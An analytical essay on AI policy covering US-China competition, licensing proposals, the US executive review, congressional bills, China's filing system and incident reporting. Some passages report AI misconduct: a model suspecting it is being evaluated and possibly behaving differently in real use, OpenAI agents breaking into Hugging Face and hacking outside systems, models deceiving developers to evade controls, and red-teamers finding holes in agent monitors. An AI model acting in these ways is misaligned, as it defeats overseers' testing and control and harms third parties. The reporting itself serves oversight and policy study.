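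The military competition is easier to document on the American side. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of the defense contractor Scale AI, told Congress that the country that best integrates new technology into warfare wins. Adoption matters as much as capability in this competition, so an army with the second-best model could win.

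In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments acted more cautiously than some of their public statements suggested. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and later posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that same week that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi Jinping said AI must stay under human control, and he also sought looser American chip controls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competitors can never wait.

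### How far apart the two countries are

Some widely quoted estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI clearly use different measures, so they do not form a trend. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower.

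The gap between two models' test scores shrinks as the test becomes easy for them. A model that scores 94% is only three points behind one that scores 97%, but it fails twice as often. Measuring the gap in months is more useful here because it indicates how long the leader could wait before its rival caught up.

On Epoch AI's capability index, with data to about the end of 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The lag has probably shortened since then, at least in hacking. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer in simulated attacks with many steps. *As the world debates the risks of AI*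 (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile."

Armstrong and colleagues see danger when two rivals are close and know it. But the US has led for more than three years without securing a permanent advantage, which suggests that a lead has not been very decisive so far. If so, publishing test results on both countries' models probably does more good than harm. AI that speeds up its own development could change that, since a lead of a few months might then grow too large for anyone to close.

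### Does race talk create the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the Transformer article, calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. As the stag hunt payoff table shows, a state that expects its rival to deploy will deploy too, even if both would rather wait, so convincing Washington that China is racing could be enough to start a race. According to Samm Sacks, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the US plan's talk of "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh describes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns of a more serious danger, that a government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centers first.

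Talk of a race is also useful to companies. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. David Sacks complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." This argument uses the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma to support deregulation. Companies with different interests draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic invokes it to support chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology.

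Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has an interest in the question, but the cyber results give some support to his argument that China could overtake the US militarily if it built powerful AI first. A state that can exploit software flaws months before its rival can find them has a real advantage, even if that advantage fades once the rival patches its systems. The Cairo Review counters that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have little if any connection to its military. That offers limited reassurance, because an army can download an open-weight model without any connection to its maker.

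There is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. China and the United States do compete on AI capability and military use, but this competition does not require either country to treat every precaution as a defeat.

### What a precaution costs against a rival

In these race models, every increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount, but real precautions vary much more in their effect on speed. Protecting model weights from theft helps preserve a lead, and reporting an accident takes little time. A state can benefit from such measures whatever its rival does, so adopting them isn't a prisoner's dilemma and doesn't require an agreement.

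Other measures use up the lead. OpenAI's two-week pause used up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, a loss that a company or a country can probably tolerate. A six-month pause in all frontier training would use up most of that lead, unless China paused as well. A government that fears its rival will accept such a measure only if it can check that the rival is doing the same, or if it could safely fall behind.

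How much a government loses through restraint also depends on whether it wants a military or a commercial lead. Keeping a strong model from the public for six months would barely affect a military lead, because the army could still use it, but it would give Chinese companies six months to win over customers.

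## Licensing: permission before a model is released

Licensing reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary safety law lets a company release a model unless a regulator or a court finds something wrong with it, while a licensing law makes the company wait until the regulator is satisfied. The difference matters most where evidence about a risk is limited, as it is for biological weapons, because uncertainty then counts against release. However, the company loses sales while it waits, and its rivals keep working.

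Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out an early version of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that capabilities spread quickly after release. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, which might include licenses to develop or deploy frontier models. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

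Congress has considered licensing since 2023. A framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office that year would have required companies that build models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would have needed programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a later proposal for federal testing, but neither proposal became law.

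### The steps of a license

A licensing system first needs a threshold for whom it covers. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. A model with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. At 40% of their peak speed, 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations.

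The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can do this calculation before training starts, as the maker of the March model could. The calculation doesn't show whether the model will be dangerous. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, but nobody can apply it until the model exists. The two work reasonably well together if compute determines which models must be tested and the test results determine which of them need permission for release.

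The company then applies with a safety case. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe several kinds of argument it could make. The simplest is that the model cannot do the harm in question, for example because it gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen. If the model can help, the company might argue that its filters and monitoring would stop the user. It could also argue that the model reliably refuses, but this is harder to establish because the regulator has to predict the model's behavior in situations nobody has tested.

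The company, a private evaluator or the government next tests the model. The regulator then approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions. It might clear the March model for software firms but not for unsupervised diagnosis, and require its maker to report serious failures. The regulator also has to decide which updates need a new application. Requiring one for every small repair would delay fixes, but never requiring one would let the company win approval for one model and gradually replace it with another.

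If a licensed model later proves dangerous, the regulator can suspend the license. Suspension works for a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights, so for an open-weight model the regulator has to get the original decision right.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

American regulators have licensed dangerous technologies for decades, in quite different ways.

| | What the regulator approves | Main evidence | After approval |
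|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A design, its production and each aircraft | Engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests | The regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet |
| Drugs | A product for stated uses | Laboratory studies and trials on people | The maker reports side effects, and the regulator can withdraw approval |
| Nuclear reactors | A plant at a particular site | Analysis of possible accidents, and inspection during construction | Inspectors work at the plant, and the regulator can order a shutdown |

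Aircraft certification has the most exact safety standard. A failure that would destroy an airliner should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate this probability because they know how often parts fail and can work out what happens when several fail together. Nobody can make such an estimate for a neural network, so an AI license would rest on weaker evidence even if the regulator were equally strict.

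Aviation also shows how a license can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. A foreign regulator can therefore be a useful check on a domestic one if it has the authority and information to act.

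Drug approval fits AI less well because it depends on a stated use. A trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure, but no trial could show that a general-purpose model is safe for everything its customers might ask of it. A regulator could license the March model for diagnosis and leave other uses unregulated, as drug regulators do when doctors prescribe a medicine for an unapproved purpose. That would protect hospital patients, but it wouldn't stop hackers from using the model.

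Drug law shows the risk of letting a product go on sale by default when a review deadline passes. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When an application for thalidomide arrived in 1960, the reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but it never went on general sale in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the rule so that a company could not sell a new drug until the agency approved it, however long the review took.

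OpenAI has proposed a weaker rule than the one Kelsey worked under. In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, says OpenAI's blueprint would require testing by CAISI before release. However, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline. The institute concludes that the rule would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A deadline reasonably protects developers from an agency that never answers, but this one would also benefit them whenever the agency was short of staff.

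Nuclear licensing is the closest precedent for licensing AI training, because a company needs permission before it builds a reactor as well as before it runs one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors permanently at each operating plant. Permanent inspectors could work for AI, since only a few American companies train frontier models. The timing is much harder to copy, because a review of several years is tolerable for a reactor license that lasts up to 40 years, but a frontier model may be out of date in months.

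### The American review

The federal government now reviews some frontier models before release under a system it calls voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order concerns cyber capability and requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" using a classified set of tests. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help the government choose those partners. One clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing.

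The length of the review was disputed. A rejected May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR. If three companies each finished a covered model every two months, they would submit 18 a year. The government would then have about 1.5 models under review at a time if each review took 30 days, and 4.4 if each took 90. With 90-day reviews, each company would finish its next model before the government had finished reviewing the last.

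The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies ways a voluntary review could miss dangerous models. Developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, and the sensitive model information collected under it could attract attackers.

Events soon cast doubt on whether the arrangement was voluntary. According to LawAI, a legal research group, an export-control order of June 12 in effect made Anthropic withdraw its model Fable 5. LawAI calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government's power to stop a model came from export law, not from the June 2 order.

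In July, the dispute moved to the companies' lists of early users. Anthropic had chosen the early users of its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the companies now needed government approval for these lists, through a program called Gold Eagle. CNBC cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Both accounts can be partly true, because a company may have no legal duty to accept the government's choices and still judge it unwise to refuse, especially after the June 12 order.

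The administration finalized its framework in August. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had not published it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still treated approval before release as the administration's practice.

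The government has a decent reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify, because neither companies nor Congress can then tell whether the government is applying the same rules to every developer. The current review can delay a release much as a license would, but it lacks the published rules and right of appeal that normally come with a license.

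### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Rep. Trahan |
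| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Rule for release | The developer needs approval first | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Covers testing before internal use | Approval applies to release | Yes | The July version let emergency orders reach internal use |
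| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | Yes | No |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model. If the regulator is undecided, the model stays off the market. When a regulator has only the power to block a release, the developer can go ahead unless an official is willing to stop it, and officials may hesitate to stop a product worth billions of dollars on uncertain evidence.

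The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed examiners. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of the bill made a Commerce Department official responsible for licensing and overseeing the private organizations that check developers. It also set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. That version classified companies by size as well as compute. A "large" developer had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, and it had more obligations to the government than a smaller one. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-led the original bill, has not formally signed on to the revised one.

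Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company whose agents broke into another firm's systems might have to pay for the damage. It would also let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

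A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability. Suppose CAISI ruled that a model's cyber capability could grow by no more than half in six months. CAISI would need a stable scale for cyber capability, and the company would learn only after training that it had broken the rule. If CAISI instead limited compute, or the share of research that AI does without human direction, the company could plan for the limit before training. That share would still be hard to measure, because the records look much the same whether a researcher checks an agent's work or approves it without reading it.

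The statement by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), adds that the bill includes civil penalties and leaves states free to pass stronger rules. The bill's greatest weakness is its start date. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those provisions would begin in July 2028. Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones, so open-weight models would probably have passed today's best public American models well before then.

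The bills have moved toward what safety groups asked for in the autumn. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked that the government rather than the companies set binding standards, and that evaluators examine models before both internal and external deployment. That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that included a legal duty of care and a power to block models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

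### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress that would make models much harder to block. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the text that Politico obtained in October. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government would also have to prove its case in court.

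Under this test, the government could not block the March model for enabling thieves to take $500,000 from each of 1,000 small banks, because the total would be only $500 million. The word "imminent" could exclude even worse harms, because someone who used a model to make a pathogen might need months in a laboratory. The model would be public throughout those months.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

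*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, which seems plausible given how the government stopped Fable 5. The best defense of the draft is that a high legal standard for stopping a model, together with a court hearing, protects companies from officials who would use safety as a pretext, though a court could also review decisions made under a lower standard.

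A few weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went considerably further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

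The proposed 90-day wait would set a developer back by less than 90 days, because its researchers could still work with older models and its customers might already have the new one. But if AI does most of the research by then, a developer that can't use its strongest model for 90 days could lose nearly 90 days of progress. The setback therefore grows as self-improvement gets stronger, which is also when the public has most to gain from a delay.

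### China's filing system

China already requires something close to a license for public AI services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The procedure is formally a filing, but in practice companies have waited for clearance before opening a chatbot to the public. Baidu did so before opening Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, 2023. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 services.

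A technical standard from 2024 sets out what the provider must check. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and unreliable answers. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples from the model must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

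These tests mostly cover what a chatbot tells the public. The standard mentions malicious software, biological weapons and AI that deceives people or copies itself, but only as longer-term concerns that deserve attention. It sets no pass mark for them, so a model could meet every numerical requirement and still be very good at hacking.

The measures also exempt organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore don't cover internal use, and probably don't cover much of the risk from weights that a Chinese company publishes for users abroad. China's system shows that a government can require a check before release without stopping its companies from competing, but it provides less evidence about how a demanding test of dangerous capabilities would affect those companies.

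### Who gains from a license

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies support rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Company staff helped write the 2023 paper that proposed licensing, so the suspicion is understandable. A spending threshold can address much of this concern by exempting a company that has spent $5 million on AI development while requiring a safety case from one that has spent $1 billion and can afford it.

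Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and a high threshold does not prevent this. Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's blueprint would both give the government less power to block a model than the SAFE AI Act would. Government evaluators, like those in the SAFE AI Act, do not depend on developers for contracts, though some will hope to work for a developer later.

### The First Amendment

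American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes a person get permission before speaking. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had needed a license to publish encryption code. The court treated the code as speech and the licensing requirement as an unlawful prior restraint. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court could decide it.

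A developer that wants to publish model weights could make a similar argument. The government would probably reply that people run weights rather than read them. Another appeals court accepted a version of that reasoning in 2001, when it upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech but allowed the government to regulate what the software does. A hosted model looks even more like a product, although the company could argue that its answers are speech.

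The Supreme Court has also allowed some licensing of speech under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and carry the burden of proof. An AI license with published standards, a short deadline and fast review by a judge would have the best chance of surviving a challenge. But the regulator would then have to defend a refusal in court with evidence that may be uncertain or classified.

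### Thresholds and tests that stop working

The 2023 Senate framework used GPT-4 as its example of a sophisticated model. GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier, and a licensing requirement set at its level would cover a great many ordinary products. A compute threshold, by contrast, covers too little as it ages. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A model just as dangerous would then fall well below a threshold of 10^26.

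A regulator could revise the threshold every year, but it would first have to decide what the threshold is for, because one number cannot serve both to identify new, poorly understood models for examination and to control a particular danger, such as a certain level of hacking skill. A threshold for examining new models should rise as the most capable models improve, while one for controlling a danger should stay where it is until defenses improve, even though more companies cross it each year.

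A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A regulator therefore needs evidence from real use as well as good behavior under test.

### Models that never need a license

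A rule that applies only from public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal evaluations. It would also miss a model that a company keeps for its own research. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment address this, as would the wait Amodei proposes before a new model helps build its successor. Regulators would have to decide what counts as internal deployment, because developers have to run a model to test it. Requiring permission to connect a model to the internet or to the company's research systems is probably more workable than requiring permission to run it.

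Licensing is harder to enforce for foreign models. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host an unlicensed Chinese model, and most hospitals and banks would comply. But a criminal could still run a downloaded copy, and a foreign army could use the model without an American license.

A licensing review mainly reduces a company's commercial lead over Chinese competitors, since the government can use the model during the review. In a 30-day review the company loses a month of sales, which is a third of its lead if its closest competitor is three months behind and an eighth if it is eight months behind. A 90-day review would use up all of a three-month lead.

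Refusing a license also gains only limited time. Suppose the government refuses to license the March model because it is too good at hacking, and open-weight models are six or seven months behind at it. By September or October, anyone may be able to download an equally capable one. The refusal is worthwhile if software firms and banks use those months to find and fix their security flaws, perhaps with supervised access to the same model. Otherwise, it delays attacks without making them less likely to succeed.

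## Monitoring: audits, incident reports and rules for particular uses

A model can pass every test before release and still fail in a hospital, because no test covers everything that customers will ask of it. Monitoring means watching a model in use and acting on the problems found. It delays a company much less than a license does, since the model is already on sale. But it works only if somebody notices a failure and reports it to people who can still do something about it.

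The company that hosts a model usually sees the most of how it is used, because every request passes through its servers. It can keep logs, run classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous requests) and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. But it sees only text and rarely learns the consequences. The maker of the March model can look up the dose its model suggested but doesn't know whether the patient recovered. The hospital knows this, but only for its own patients.

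A company's monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier gap affecting its chemical and biological safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months. METR's *Updates*, a list of publications from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes two exercises in 2026 that tested monitoring systems by attacking them. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. If one or two people can find vulnerabilities in three weeks, a capable agent probably could too.

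### From a wrong dose to a repair

Suppose a June update to the March model makes it sometimes use outdated figures when it reads a long file. In hospitals, it suggests doses of blood thinner based on old kidney tests instead of newer ones. The fault affects one case note in 2,000, so a hospital that runs 4,000 notes a month gets two wrong doses, which look like ordinary slips. Across 1,000 hospitals of that size, there are 2,000 wrong doses a month.

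1. **Detection.** A pharmacist spots a wrong dose and corrects it. The process stalls here if the pharmacist treats it as a one-off, as most people would.
2. **Diagnosis.** The hospital has to connect the error to the model. It can't if nobody recorded which version was running and what it had read.
3. **Report to the maker.** The hospital's contract is often with a software vendor that builds on the model. A vendor that fears a lawsuit may adjust its own filters and tell nobody.
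4. **Reproduction.** The maker has to make the fault happen again. That is difficult if privacy rules keep the hospital from sharing the file.
5. **Report to a government.** The maker or the hospital tells a regulator, unless no rule requires it and neither wants the attention.
6. **Warning to others.** A bank is using the same model to approve loans on outdated incomes. The health regulator may have no routine way to warn the bank's regulator.
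7. **Correction.** The maker repairs the hosted model. Customers who run their own copy, or who have stayed on the faulty version, still have the fault.

If each step worked nine times in ten, a wrong dose would lead to a full correction only 48% of the time. If more hospitals reported faults, the first three steps would work better. But the last four depend on the maker and the regulators, so even if the maker were certain to hear of the fault, it would be fully corrected 66% of the time.

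### Regulators that already watch a field

Some of these steps fall under rules that predate frontier models. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the Food and Drug Administration, and a hospital has ten working days to report a death. These rules apply if the diagnostic assistant counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker sells it for. They may not apply when a doctor puts the same question to a general chatbot, because it isn't sold as a medical device.

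Banks have a faster rule, which requires them to tell their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted their business. A model that approves bad loans because it uses outdated incomes disrupts nothing at first, so the bank might find the fault only when borrowers stop paying. A lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its main reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. This gives a few thousand applicants a chance to notice that the bank used the wrong income.

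A 2022 law will require operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, once the government's detailed rule is in force. This would cover an attack carried out with AI, but not a model that gives engineers slightly worse advice.

Defense is the least visible field. A 2023 Pentagon directive required senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A model that plans supply routes isn't a weapon, so the army's use of the March model would probably fall outside that review. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

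Sector regulators know their field and can punish a hospital or a bank, which an AI regulator may not be able to do. But when the same fault affects every sector, each regulator sees only the part in its own. Confidential reporting, as used in aviation, could partly solve this. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, controllers and mechanics, and it now receives roughly 100,000 a year. NASA cannot punish anyone, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI could take reports from hospitals, banks and armies, and someone who read them together might notice that all three had trouble with outdated figures.

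### What the frontier laws require

A newer set of laws applies to the developers themselves. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that center on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU AI Act places similar duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

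| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | More than 10^25 operations, unless the developer shows that the model poses no systemic risk |
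| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

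The American fines alone give companies of this size little reason to report incidents. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. A state fine might still hurt the developer by leading to bad publicity or lawsuits.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. California's "critical safety incidents" are of four kinds:

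- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

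None of these items covers the wrong doses, even if they killed 40 patients. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injury, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the last item describes. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a single death. Its code of practice allows ten days to report a death and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the break-in involved internal models, which Kwon and Casper noted the rules may not cover.

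Reporting deadlines also start late. California's 15-day period runs from the discovery of an incident, so a safeguard can fail unnoticed for eleven months before the period begins.

California keeps the reports confidential. Its first yearly summary, with identifying details removed, is due in January 2027, so the public can't yet judge how well the system works. In an early dispute over a company's published promises, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. The American Enterprise Institute report defends the states' approach because the technology changes faster than detailed rules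 can. That is true, but the approach also lets companies word their own promises loosely.

The EU's rules for particular uses come closest to covering the hospital. The AI Act classes AI used in medical devices, hiring, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and some other areas as high-risk. Organizations that use such systems must assign a person to oversee them, keep logs for at least six months and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. A developer that replaces its model every two months will release ten more before August 2028.

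### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

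1. Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
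4. An independent committee of the board of directors hears from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Banks divide up risk control similarly. The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will receive a warning and not act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the auditors might have learned of the warnings, but it would still have had to overrule the executives.

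Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have settled standards to audit against. That is tolerable for a first round, but the companies' early audits may be hard to compare.

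Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, so a signatory that does nothing breaks no new law. A company that told customers or investors it had an auditor when it didn't could face a claim of deception, but one that admitted to missing the deadline would be much safer. The administration could also pressure a company, as it did Anthropic in June, but only if it cared about the accord. Dario Amodei called the document only "a start", and the text mentions that laws might eventually follow.

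### METR inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside assessment so far took place at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, after the company promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. METR was the first to publish a major assessment under these terms, though Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders can hardly judge from the company's released products.

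Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took up the time of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. The evaluators held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

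METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, the kind with a clear goal and a checkable result, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or by 3 times. Its main measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks:

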